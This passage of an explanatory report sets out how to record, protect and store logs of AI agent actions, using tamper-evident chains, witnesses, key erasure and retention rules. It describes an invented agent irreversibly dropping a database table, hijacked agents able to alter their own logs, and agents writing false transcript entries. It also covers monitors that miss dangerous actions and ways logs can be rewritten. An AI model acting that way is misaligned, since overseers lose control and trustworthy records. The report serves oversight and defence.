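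In this format, "success" in a record written before an action means that the agent had permission to go ahead, so anyone counting successes has to check whether each record was written beforehand. The timing label is also only a claim by the recorder. Sharif's worked example includes a record of a call to a sanctions-screening service that is marked as written before the call, but it gives the call's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance.

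Mih concentrates on the difference between sending a command and observing its effect. The format gives each effect one of five statuses:

- **Planned:** the software has not sent the command.
- **Dispatched:** the software has sent the command, but the recorder has not observed a result.
- **Confirmed:** the recorder has observed a response and included its hash. Checking software must reject a confirmed record without this hash.
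- **Failed:** the software attempted the action and reported that it failed.
- **Reverted:** someone or something has undone the effect.

A "dispatched" status is most useful when no reply arrives. If the connection drops just after a command to delete a database table goes out, the table may or may not still exist. The recorder would have to guess if the log allowed only "success" and "failure", but an investigator who sees "dispatched" knows to check the database.

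Even "confirmed" means only that the recorder received a reply. Mih acknowledges that the recorder would accurately log a forged success message for an action that never happened. The format also marks whether the recorder observed the action being carried out or relied on a report from the agent's software.

Mih requires a record whatever the outcome, including refusals, errors and timeouts. If the database had refused to delete `orders_archive`, a log of only completed actions would look the same as if the agent had never tried. Such a log cannot show that any safeguard ever worked, and it omits near misses, which give a corpus examples of dangerous decisions without the damage. Errors and timeouts also matter because the action may have partly taken effect before it stopped.

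Mih overstates slightly in calling the record of a blocked action "auditor-grade evidence that a gate worked", because the operator's own software may have written the record. The record also doesn't show whether other dangerous actions bypassed the gate.

### The deletion as a full record

Here is what the mail-order company's log could have contained. The recorder sits in the tool executor and gets the context and reasoning from the surrounding software. It writes the first part before sending the command:

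| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action identifier | run-0412, action 17 |
| Time | 9 June 2026, 14:03:12.418 UTC |
| Agent and operator | Database assistant, run by the mail-order company |
| Order given by | Office manager |
| Model | Example Model 4, version of 1 May 2026; temperature 1.0; seed not available |
| Agent software | Version 2.3.1 |
| Context | Full text in the separate store: standing instructions, the request to "tidy up the customer database", six tool definitions, the list of forty tables and the usage statistics |
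| Hash of context | 5c81…e07b (shortened here) |
| Reasoning | "No queries in ninety days. This table looks unused, so I will remove it." |
| Tool and version | `run_sql`, version 1.8 |
| Arguments | `DROP TABLE orders_archive;` |
| Permission | Administrator's account with full rights to all tables; the office manager supplied the credentials |
| Approval | No person asked; a rule allowing all database commands applied automatically |
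| State before | Table present, 48,210 rows |
| Recorder | Tool executor, under a separate account |
| Status | Planned |

The recorder writes the second part once the database has replied:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action identifier | run-0412, action 17 |
| Time | 9 June 2026, 14:03:12.655 UTC |
| Reply | Command completed; full text in the separate store |
| Hash of reply | b2f0…41d9 (shortened here) |
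| State after | Separate query finds 39 tables and no `orders_archive` |
| Status | Confirmed |

Neither part describes the deletion as a mistake, because nobody knew that yet. When the accountant discovers the loss three weeks later, the company should add a new entry that refers to the same action and leave the original unchanged. The original can then be replayed without including what was learned later. The context, tool definitions, permission and arguments are enough to test whether another model would delete the table or whether an approver would allow it. To let a model investigate further before deciding, the company would also need a copy of the database, since the model cannot run new queries on a row count.

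### Every action, or only suspicious ones

Recording everything takes space, and most of the records will never interest anyone. But if the company makes a full record only when an alarm goes off, for example after an error or when an automated monitor flags a command, it will lose the incidents that the alarm missed, which are often the ones it most needs to study. The deletion of `orders_archive` used valid credentials, produced no error and ended with a positive report, so an alarm that looked for failures would not have gone off.

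Alarms can also detect much less than they appear to. OpenClaw includes a security check for code that uses `eval`, a command that runs text as a program. Pirch and colleagues found that the check recognises the command only when `eval` and its parentheses are on the same line, and misses every other valid way of writing it.

The gaps also distort later tests. Anthropic's approver let through about nine of the 52 dangerous actions in its test set, or about one in six. If the company had recorded only the actions that the approver stopped, it would have had about 43 cases, and the approver would have scored perfectly on a test built from them.

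An alarm may also go off too late to record what led to an incident. For example, by the time a monitor flags a delete command, the agent has already read the misleading usage statistic that prompted the command. A recorder can keep a temporary copy of recent activity to preserve these earlier steps, but this works only if the copy goes back far enough and the alarm goes off at all.

The storage needed to record everything depends on what the records contain. Sharif estimates that 10,000 records a day take 10 to 20 megabytes, but those records contain hashes instead of full text. A context of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 kilobytes of English, so storing a full context with each of the 10,000 records would take about 4 gigabytes a day. Storing each message only once would take much less space, because most of the context repeats from one step to the next.

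Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs by default for an initial period, and keeping them longer if an incident needs investigation or the agent works in a risky setting, such as making purchases from a user's account. An alarm can then help determine which recorded logs are kept. The initial period has to be longer than the time people take to notice a problem, which was three weeks in the invented case.

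If a company cannot afford even that, it can keep full records of everything flagged and of a random sample of the rest. The sample gives an unbiased picture of ordinary work and may include incidents the alarm missed. It is unlikely to include a rare one, though. If the alarm missed the deletion of `orders_archive`, a 1% sample would have only a 1% chance of retaining it.

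## Making records hard to alter or remove

The accountant discovers the loss of `orders_archive` three weeks after the agent deleted it. During those weeks, several people and programs could change the stored record of the deletion, and some of them may have reason to.

A tamper-resistant log is hard to change, for instance because the storage device prevents overwriting. A tamper-evident log may be easy to change, but checking it reveals the change. Cryptography mostly provides evidence of tampering and does little to prevent it. How much protection the company needs depends on who it thinks might tamper with the log.

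### Who might change the log

An agent might alter or remove its own records. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the controls on file access ran with the same privileges as the software that processed the agent's inputs. Agents of this type can also modify their own code. If hostile text takes over such an agent, the agent may therefore be able to access any log kept under the same account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a job, may have their own credentials, so blocking the main agent is not always enough.

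An intruder who breaks into the machine usually wants to erase the traces of the break-in. The recorder worked correctly until the break-in, so the task is to protect the entries it had already written.

An administrator has legitimate access to the log and can alter it without breaking in. For example, an office manager who lent the agent an administrator's password might want to remove any record of having done so.

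Records are hardest to protect from the operator as a whole, meaning a company whose management, engineers and administrators all want the same change to them. Such a company controls the recorder, the storage and every key. OpenAI was in this position during the Hugging Face investigation.

| Who | Power over the log | Main defence | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Whatever its tools and credentials can reach | A recorder and log under a separate account or on another machine | Everything, if the agent gains higher rights |
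| Intruder | The whole machine, from the moment of the takeover | Keys that the recorder replaces and erases; copies sent elsewhere | Entries written after the takeover |
| Administrator | Editing, deleting or replacing the stored log | Write-once storage or a witness that the administrator does not control | Entries since the last copy or checkpoint |
| Operator as a whole | All of this, plus every key | A witness outside the company | Entries since the last checkpoint; anything false or missing from the start |

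### Linking the records together

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, which some log formats store in place of raw text. Changing one character of the input changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash if the hash function is sound. But storing a hash next to each record does little to prevent undetected edits, because whoever edits the record can compute a new hash and replace the old one.

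A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature from each record, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An agent or administrator without the private key cannot sign an altered record, but they can still delete a record without invalidating the signatures on the others.

A hash chain makes each record depend on the ones before it. If r(i) is record number i and H is the hash function, the fingerprint of that record is

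h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

where h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table shows four records from the mail-order company's log, with one record for each action and invented four-character fingerprints in place of real ones.

| Record | Original | After rewriting record 3 | After deleting record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the tables | 3fa1 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2. Read the usage statistics | 9c07 | 9c07 | 9c07 |
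| 3. Delete `orders_archive` | e45b | 71d2 | (gone) |
| 4. Report the job as finished | 08be | c96a | 5d30 |

Suppose an administrator changes record 3 into a harmless query and leaves the fingerprints alone. A checker hashes record 2's fingerprint, 9c07, together with the altered record and gets 71d2, but the log lists e45b for record 3. If the administrator replaces e45b with 71d2, the mismatch moves to record 4, whose fingerprint should now be c96a. The administrator has to recompute every fingerprint from record 3 to the end to make the log consistent again.

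To use the formula, the recorder and the checker must turn a record into exactly the same bytes, and different records must produce different bytes, which is difficult in practice. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft for signed records of agent actions, gives an example. If software joins the fields together without separating them, version "x/0" with session "123" produces the same text as version "x/01" with session "23", and someone could splice records from one session into another. The draft therefore requires a structured format that keeps the fields apart.

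### Why the chain needs a witness

A computer can recompute the fingerprints in almost no time. The last column of the table shows the log after the administrator has removed record 3, which logged the deletion, and recomputed record 4's fingerprint to follow record 2. The three remaining records form a valid chain.

Halo-record, an open-source recorder by Brian Kuan, sits inside an agent and adds one chained line to a file for each action. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes how anyone can check the file without a key or the vendor's permission. Needing no key is convenient for customers, but it also means that when a company uses halo-record alone, anyone who holds the file can rebuild it.

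A witness, a party outside the operator's control, closes this gap by periodically storing the number of records and the latest fingerprint, in this case "4" and "08be". If the company later presents three records ending in 5d30, neither value matches. Adding a dummy record would restore the count but not the fingerprint. If the log has since grown to nine records, the checker recomputes the chain up to record 4 and compares that record's fingerprint with the stored one. The witness never needs to read the records, but it cannot restore a deleted one, so the company still needs a copy of the log elsewhere.

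Kuan is right that a witness the company runs itself may satisfy its own engineers but gives a customer no extra assurance. He has a commercial interest in the point because he hopes to fund halo-record by running a witness service.

The interval between checkpoints determines how much of the log can still be rewritten. The intrusion into Hugging Face, for example, produced 17,600 recorded actions over about 108 hours, an average of about 163 an hour. At that pace, with hourly checkpoints, the witness would not yet protect about 163 records just before each new checkpoint. More would be exposed on the busiest day, July 11, when 7,677 actions averaged about 320 an hour. A checkpoint every minute would reduce the exposure to about three records at the average pace and about five on the busiest day.

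A company could also make a checkpoint after every hundred records, which limits how many records are unprotected at once but not for how long. If an agent deleted a table on Friday evening and then sat idle until Monday, the record of the deletion could stay unprotected all weekend. It is safer to limit both the time and the number of records between checkpoints, make a checkpoint when either limit is reached, and add an extra one after any action that nobody can undo.

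A signed log still needs a witness. In Msebenzi's format the operator signs every record, so an administrator without the key can no longer rebuild the chain. The operator still can, and Msebenzi acknowledges that a signer who controls every copy can keep two contradictory histories that each pass all the checks. The format also allows a signed checkpoint at the end of the file, with the number of records and the last fingerprint. The checkpoint is optional, so someone without the key could delete it along with the last few records, and the remaining file would still pass the checks.

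A check returns "INVALID" when a signature fails. It returns "UNVERIFIABLE" both when a record is missing from the middle of the log and when the checker cannot download the public key, so anyone who treats "UNVERIFIABLE" as a connection problem could overlook a deletion.

### Keys that the recorder erases

An intruder who takes over the machine may find the signing key and use it to forge old records. To defend against this, cryptographers in the 1990s devised schemes that change the key after every record and destroy the old one. Bellare and Yee (2001; first version 1998) applied the idea to access logs on computers that might be broken into. Schneier and Kelsey gave a complete construction in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*.

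One method uses a message authentication code, a tag computed from a message and a secret key, which anyone with the same key can check. The recorder shares a starting key, A(1), with a trusted machine elsewhere. It tags the fingerprint of record 1 with A(1), computes A(2) as the hash of A(1), and erases A(1). It then tags the next fingerprint with A(2), and so on. Computing the next key is easy, but nobody can work backwards from one key to the key before it.

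An intruder who arrives just after record 3 therefore finds only A(4). The intruder can delete record 3 but cannot write a replacement with a valid tag without A(3). The trusted machine still has A(1), so it can compute all the later keys and check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey also derive an encryption key from each A(i), which prevents the intruder from reading the earlier records.

An intruder who gets in before the recorder has erased A(3) can forge record 3, and can write anything in the records made after the takeover. An operator that controls the trusted machine can also use the starting key to recreate all the keys. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) reduced this problem by using public-key signatures to separate writing a log from verifying it, so an outside auditor can check the log without being able to forge it. However, an operator that secretly kept the first private key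 could still forge the log.

Cutting off the end of the log is a subtler attack. Records 1 and 2 keep their valid tags, so a log cut off after record 2 looks like one that ended early. Schneier and Kelsey address this with a closing entry, which the intruder cannot forge at an earlier position, but a log that is still running has no closing entry yet.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes NITRO, a Linux logging system designed to reveal when an intruder has shortened the log. NITRO combines the tags of all the records so far into one running tag and updates it with each new record, overwriting the old value. To cut the log back to an earlier record undetected, an intruder would need the running tag as it stood when that record was added. NITRO occasionally saves copies of the tag to disk, but encrypts them first. An earlier system, KennyLoggings,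 saved every tag unencrypted, so an intruder could shorten the log and present the old tag that matched.

The saved copies also help the auditor locate a change. With NITRO, the auditor recomputes the tags and compares them with the saved copies. The records are intact up to the last copy that matches. A single tag for the whole log would show only that something had changed.

### The cost of signing every system call

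NITRO records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, and a busy computer produces an enormous number of them. It cannot delay signing these records, because an attack's traces reach the log only a moment before the intruder gains full control, and earlier research showed that an intruder can alter records while they wait in a queue. NITRO therefore signs each record immediately, inside the core of the operating system, using the same eBPF facility as Pirch and colleagues' monitor.

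Zhao and colleagues tested it on seven heavy workloads, such as a simulated mail server, on machines with 36 processor cores. They report processing overheads 10 to 25 times lower than those of existing systems in these stress tests, and 2 to 10 times lower in more ordinary use. The figures for lost records are more striking:

| System | Protects against later changes? | Records lost across the seven workloads |
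|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 4.9% |
| eAudit with NITRO's signing method added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| NITRO | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

Simply adding signatures to eAudit, a fast existing logger, made it lose far more records. Zhao and colleagues reasonably conclude that signing and the rest of the logger must be designed together. Some of NITRO's advantage comes from its compact records, which average 24 bytes in the mail-server test, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger.

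Calling NITRO's losses "near-zero" is fair by comparison, but 2% of an investigation's evidence could include the most important record. If a logger drops a record before tagging it, the remaining log still passes every check. Dropping the record after tagging it makes the log look as though somebody has tampered with it.

These limits are mostly irrelevant to a log of tool calls, since even 320 actions an hour is a trivial load. They matter to a company that records at the operating system level to catch what happens inside a script.

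### Proving one record among a million

A chain is awkward when an outsider needs to check only one record. Suppose the company wants to prove to a customer that the log the witness saw contains the record of the deletion. The customer has to follow the chain from that record to the witness's fingerprint, which requires data from every record in between.

A Merkle tree shortens this. The recorder hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing the results until one hash, called the root, is left. With four records, it computes one hash for records 1 and 2, another for 3 and 4, and the root from those two. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the company supplies the record, the hash of record 4 and the joint hash of 1 and 2. The customer recomputes the root from these and compares it with the one the witness stored.

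Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 records has 20 levels of pairing, so a proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares proof sizes for one record among 80 million: 800 megabytes with a hash chain and 3 kilobytes with a prototype tree. The customer also sees none of the other records, only a few hashes.

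Crosby and Wallach designed their tree for an untrusted operator. Such an operator could build a valid tree on Monday, delete a record, and build a different valid tree on Tuesday. Crosby and Wallach therefore add a second kind of proof, which shows that the tree behind a new root still contains every record the old root covered, in the same order. An operator that had removed one of those records could not produce this proof.

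Publishing roots gives little protection unless someone asks for these proofs. If the operator knows that nobody will check a particular root, it can tamper with the records that root covers. It could also show different roots to different people. Crosby and Wallach's design requires everyone who submits a record to pass the resulting root on to auditors immediately, and it needs at least one auditor whom the operator cannot corrupt.

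### Public logs, linked logs and write-once storage

An agent's operator can publish evidence of its records in a public transparency log, an append-only list that anyone can inspect. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which lists the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?* that it is built on the kind of Merkle tree that Crosby and Wallach describe. The operator can keep the records themselves private by submitting only its latest fingerprint or root. Msebenzi sensibly forbids operators to call such records "third-party attested", since the public log stores what it receives without checking it against the agent's actions.

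Companies that deal with each other can also act as witnesses to each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that regularly write each other's latest fingerprint into their own logs. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) extends the idea to services whose operators distrust one another. If a booking agency and an airline did this, the agency could not rewrite last week's log undetected, because the airline's log would contain a fingerprint that no longer matched. The method works without a central witness, but it does not protect the logs if the partners collude.

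Schneier and Kelsey write that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting the log, and that preventing deletion requires a medium that accepts each entry only once, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. They cite an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Modern write-once storage may be a service that blocks overwriting or deleting a file before a set date. Crosby and Wallach caution that the security of write-only appliances depends on their working correctly. If ordinary software on ordinary disks enforces the write-once rule, a person with full control of the machine may be able to bypass it.

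Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. They say that a machine with a reliable connection always available can send each entry to a trusted computer as it is created. Most agents already have such a connection because they need it to reach their model. For the mail-order company, sending every record straight to a write-once account that its administrators cannot manage would probably do more good than a sophisticated key scheme, because the record would stay readable, while a tag or fingerprint could only show that something was missing.

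### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines most of these methods and describes a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. Each record covers the proposed action, the rules that applied, any human approval, the command as it ran, and its effects. It also identifies the sources the agent consulted, the versions of the code, and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model providers may prohibit logging it.

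The recorder links the records in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch, normally 100 records. It then hashes the root of the new tree together with the result for the previous batch, so a missing batch can be detected. It publishes the 32-byte result on a blockchain, which acts as the witness. A blockchain is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain and that no single party can easily rewrite.

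To test the design, the researchers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 records at ten positions, including the last two. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at every position except the last, where there is no later record to expose the change. Adding the Merkle tree caught all ten. The researchers also tested ten forks, which are second versions of the history that share its beginning with the original. Neither the chain nor the tree detected any of the forks, but a comparison with the published results caught them all.

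The detection rates for edits and deletions overstate how well the simpler methods work. Someone who recomputed every later fingerprint would have left no broken link, so the nine-in-ten rate must come from tampering that skipped this step. The fork test is closer to what a competent insider would do, and in that test the chain and tree detected nothing without an outside witness. The full system's perfect scores come from a single run of ten attempts for each type of attack. They confirm that the software implements the mathematics correctly, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker.

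The system's overhead is low. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that making a record takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging in the same test. About one record in a hundred takes some 30 milliseconds because it completes a batch, which requires the software to prepare a blockchain transaction. That delay is still short compared with most tool calls. A smaller trial with 38 events from real coding agents showed the same general pattern, with lower times.

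Publishing the results for 100,000 records would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a major blockchain, but about $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At the lower rate, publishing the results for the whole 17,600-action log from Hugging Face would cost about 40 cents. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices.

They also assume one record per second, so a batch of 100 stays unpublished for at most 100 seconds. At 163 actions an hour, the same batch would take about 37 minutes to fill. Smaller batches would shorten the delay, and batches of ten would cost only about $23 per 100,000 records. An operator might also delay publication on purpose, and outsiders would notice only if someone monitored the schedule.

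Whether a blockchain is worth using depends on who needs to be convinced. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. Two companies that already agree on an auditor may do better with a transparency log or a time-stamping authority, which signs a fingerprint together with the current time. The researchers argue for a blockchain when the parties have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust. Even then, the parties have to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and the operator has to hand over the actual records. If the operator has lost them, the published result proves only that a log existed. The study did not test the system against these alternatives.

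### False entries and missing ones

All these methods protect a record once it is in the log, but none can show that it was true when it was entered. Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious client can insert garbage, which their tree will preserve. The false entries that agents wrote into their own transcripts during the Hugging Face incident would have passed every check in this section, as long as nobody changed them afterwards. According to Msebenzi's draft, a valid record proves that the operator committed to a particular account of an action, but not that the account is accurate or even which model was involved.

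These methods also cannot show that the recorder entered every action. A valid chain with 17,600 records looks the same whether the agent took 17,600 actions or 20,000. Agent Flight Recorder excludes completeness from its goals because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no record to protect. It suggests that special hardware could one day prove to outsiders that the software handling the agent's tool calls is a known, unmodified version. That would make it harder for an operator to switch off recording unnoticed, but actions that bypass this software would still go unrecorded.

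The best available way to detect missing records is to compare logs from independent capture points. Suppose the tool executor's log contains 40 database commands from a run, and the database's own log contains those 40 plus one that deletes `orders_archive`. The executor may have failed to record the command, another program may have used the same credentials, or someone may have removed the entry. The discrepancy would not be visible in either log alone, and anyone who wanted to hide the command would have had to suppress it in both.

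Comparing logs from two recorders is reliable only to the extent that the recorders are independent. If each independently missed 2% of actions at random, both would miss the same action about four times in 10,000. In practice, one crash or overload may affect both, and one administrator may be able to edit both. The logs could also agree but be wrong if both recorders copied the same false report from the agent's software. Some actions leave a trace in only one place, so there is nothing to compare.

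A second record protects against tampering by the operator as a whole only if it belongs to someone else, such as a bank, a cloud provider or the victim of an attack. The operator cannot rewrite another company's log, but it may have to persuade that company to share it.

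## Storing the records and deciding who may read them

A company that gets such a request has good reasons to hesitate. A complete log gathers material that used to be spread across mailboxes, databases and password stores, so a thief who takes the log gets all of it.

Personal data mostly enters the records through the agent's context. The agent in the invented case read only table names and usage statistics. A more careful agent would have looked at some rows of `orders_archive` before deciding, and the recorder would have stored the customer names and addresses in them. A copy of the table kept for replays would hold all 48,210 rows.

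Credentials enter the log through configuration files, tool arguments and error messages. Nobody needs the actual credential to understand or replay a decision, so the recorder should replace it with a label, such as "administrator credential 3", before writing the entry. Filters miss some credentials, so the company should also change any that turn up in a log.

The record of a successful attack also serves as instructions for repeating it. The agent's logged reasoning can also contain guesses about people, which may be wrong. For example, an agent that answers customers' emails might write that a customer is probably ill or short of money.

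### Separate rights to write and to read

The program that adds entries has no need to read old ones, and the people who read entries have no need to change them. One workable division of rights is:

| Role | May write | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder | New entries only | Nothing already in the log |
| Operator's staff | Notes, as new entries | Alerts and summaries; full text only for a stated reason |
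| Investigator | Findings, as new entries | Full records of the incident, for a limited time |
| Evaluator | Labels, in a separate collection | Redacted copies of selected records |
| Affected person | A challenge or correction, as a new entry | The action that affected them and their own data |
| The agents themselves | Nothing directly | Nothing |

Shi and DiFranzo describe similar differences in what people need. Developers need the detailed sequence of actions, operators need current warnings, and auditors need the permissions and the version of each policy in force. Outside investigators need permission to read the most. If they may only request records, as at OpenAI, they also need a complete index.

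Each time someone reads the records, a separate access log should record their name, the time, the records they opened and the reason. The access log should leave out the records' contents, or it becomes as sensitive as the records themselves. Someone outside the group of readers also has to check the entries, because unchecked entries won't deter misuse.

Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, for example when an automated system flags possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot suppress or change. Anthropic calls this log "tamper-proof", which may be true with respect to the reviewers, but a customer who distrusts the whole company needs more. Eligible customers can add audit logs of access and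 encryption keys that they manage themselves.

Agents should not be able to read the log they appear in, because it contains other users' data and could help an agent work out what the monitors detect. An agent that needs to remember earlier work can have a separate memory. Agents that analyse logs for investigators are an exception, but giving them access is risky. If hidden instructions hijacked the original agent, the record contains those instructions, and the analysing agent may follow them too. The analysing agent should get only the records it needs, and no tools that could send data out or change anything.

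The people affected by an agent's actions are in the weakest position in practice. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can have a complete technical trace while the person affected has no notice, no identifier for the action and no way to have it corrected. Of the 63 documents they examined, only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. Surapani and colleagues also argue that people should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority. But a right to read the record does little for a customer who doesn't know that an agent deleted their order history, so the company has to tell them first.

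### Deleting from a log that nobody may edit

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, people can in many circumstances require a company to erase data about them. But deleting a record from a hash chain leaves a detectable break. The usual solution is to encrypt each record with its own key and destroy the key, instead of the record, when the data must be erased.

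For each record r(i), the recorder generates a random key k(i) and stores only the encrypted text

c(i) = E(k(i), r(i))

where E is the encryption function. The chain then covers the encrypted text instead of the original:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), c(i))

The keys go into a separate store, where the company can delete them. If it deletes k(3), nobody can read record 3, but c(3) remains in place, so every fingerprint still matches, including the one the witness stored.

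The method depends on several details:

- **Copies.** The company has to destroy every backup of the key, along with any readable copy of the record that an investigator or evaluator has made.
- **Leftover hashes.** If the log also contains hashes of the original text, the recorder should protect them against guessing by mixing in a random value and storing that value with the key, so that the company destroys both together.
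- **Repetition.** A customer's email that an agent reads at step 5 of a 60-step run is normally part of the context for the remaining 55 steps. If the recorder stores each message once, under its own key, the company has one key to destroy instead of 55. The agent may still have repeated the customer's name in its own reasoning.
- **Substituted keys.** Under some common encryption methods, a dishonest operator can prepare an encrypted text that opens as two different records under two different keys. Storing a fingerprint of the right key in the log prevents the operator from choosing between them later.

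Whether a regulator accepts a destroyed key as erasure is a legal question that the encryption cannot settle.

Destroying keys also creates a new way to hide evidence. An office manager who could not remove the record of the deletion without breaking the chain could destroy the record's key instead, making it unreadable and leaving the chain intact. The company should require two people to approve the destruction of a key, log who did it and why, and forbid it for any record under investigation. The company itself could still decide to ignore these rules, so an outside party could hold a second copy of each key until the retention period ends.

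A corpus can lose test cases, because nobody can replay a record without its key. Incidents involving people's data will disappear from it sooner than those involving only code, so the remaining corpus would contain too few of the cases that matter most to the public.

The company can reduce the loss by encrypting each field of a record with its own key and combining the fields' hashes in a Merkle tree. It could then destroy the key to a customer's address and still prove that the command, the time and the permission are unaltered. It can also make a redacted copy for the corpus, replacing real customers with invented ones. Somebody independent should compare that copy with the original while the original is still readable.

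### How long the records last

Many records disappear simply because their retention period ends. A company that uses a hosted model has to consider two copies, its own and the model provider's.

The provider usually keeps its copy for only a short time. Anthropic deletes what customers send and receive through its API, the interface that other software uses to call the model, within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. It makes exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and services where the customer controls the period. Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data* quotes a similar default from OpenAI, which keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days. In the invented case, the agent deleted the table on 9 June and the accountant noticed on 30 June, which leaves at most nine days to ask the provider for its copy.

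Even that may be optimistic. Anthropic's developer page *API and data retention* states that Anthropic does not retain prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models. It gives much longer periods for some agent products. Transcripts from Anthropic's hosted agent service remain until the customer deletes them. Organisations that use its compliance tools get transcripts of coding sessions run on their employees' machines. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set another period. A customer therefore has to check the terms of the particular product.

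Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not store prompts or responses after answering. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it might know that a session looked harmful but be unable to see why. The customer can keep its own log, but the contract prevents investigations that start from the provider's records, such as a search for the same failure across many customers. Ezell and colleagues accept this limitation but suggest that strict conditions for getting such a contract could reduce misuse. They would do less to prevent accidents, since an honest company's agent can also delete the wrong database table.

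In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its Mythos-class models, including for customers with zero-retention contracts. It argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping one will work. Anthropic has since offered eligible organisations the option of keeping the safety data in their own storage instead.

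Anthropic's rule depends on the model. Ezell and colleagues would also keep records longer depending on what the agent does, even when nobody has reported a problem. Their examples include agents that make purchases, help with financial decisions or view weapon-related content. The lost table is a reason to add actions that nobody can undo. A company that checks some of its data only once a year may need to keep the records of such actions for more than a year, even if it deletes the rest after two months.

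### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum periods for keeping logs, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I. The minimum periods would probably apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to one that tidies a shop's database.

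Three articles deal with logs:

- **Article 12** concerns the design of the system. In the wording of the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, covers events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after its sale, and to monitoring its operation. Only remote biometric identification systems get a list of minimum contents, which includes the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.
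- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Article 26(6)** places the same minimum on deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can override it. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires of them.

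None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, citing delays in preparing technical standards. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

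The three articles do not require tamper-evident logs. They contain nothing about hash chains, signatures, write-once storage or an outside witness, and an ordinary text file that an administrator can edit could satisfy their wording. They also do not require the logs to include the full context needed for a replay. Technical standards, or the guidelines that the Commission has to issue on Articles 12 and 26, could require more.

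The six-month minimum is also a weaker defence against deletion requests than it looks, because data protection law takes precedence over Article 26(6) and a company still has to justify keeping personal data in its logs. datenschutz-notizen, a data protection blog, calls the minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, which is reasonable for planning. Article 26(6) also requires deployers to keep only the logs "under their control", and a deployer whose agent runs entirely on a provider's servers may control very few.

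### Keeping incidents out of training data

A stored incident can end up in the training data for later models, which researchers call contamination when the incident is also used as a test. A model trained on a record of the `orders_archive` loss that explains what went wrong may pass a test based on that loss by reproducing an answer from its training data.

An incident record can enter a model's training data in several ways. The company might publish the incident, and a developer might then collect the page with other web data. A developer might also train on the incident deliberately to correct the fault, which is sensible but spoils the record as a test. Or an employee might paste the record into a personal chatbot account. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that consumers can allow the company to use their chats and coding sessions to improve its models. For API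 customers, Anthropic promises not to train on retained data without express permission.

Replaying an incident to test a hosted model carries some risk, because it sends the full situation to that model's developer. An evaluator should first check the developer's terms on training and retention. Zero retention is an advantage for a corpus, though a drawback for investigators.

Evaluators can also put a unique string of random characters in every file. Developers can search for the string and exclude the files from training, and a model that can complete the string was probably trained on them. Excluding the files depends on the developers' cooperation, and a news article that retells the incident won't contain the string. It is safer to keep some incidents entirely private, record who has received each of the others, and note the date each became public. Evaluators can then be more suspicious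 of a pass if the model's training data is more recent than that date.

### Privacy against complete capture

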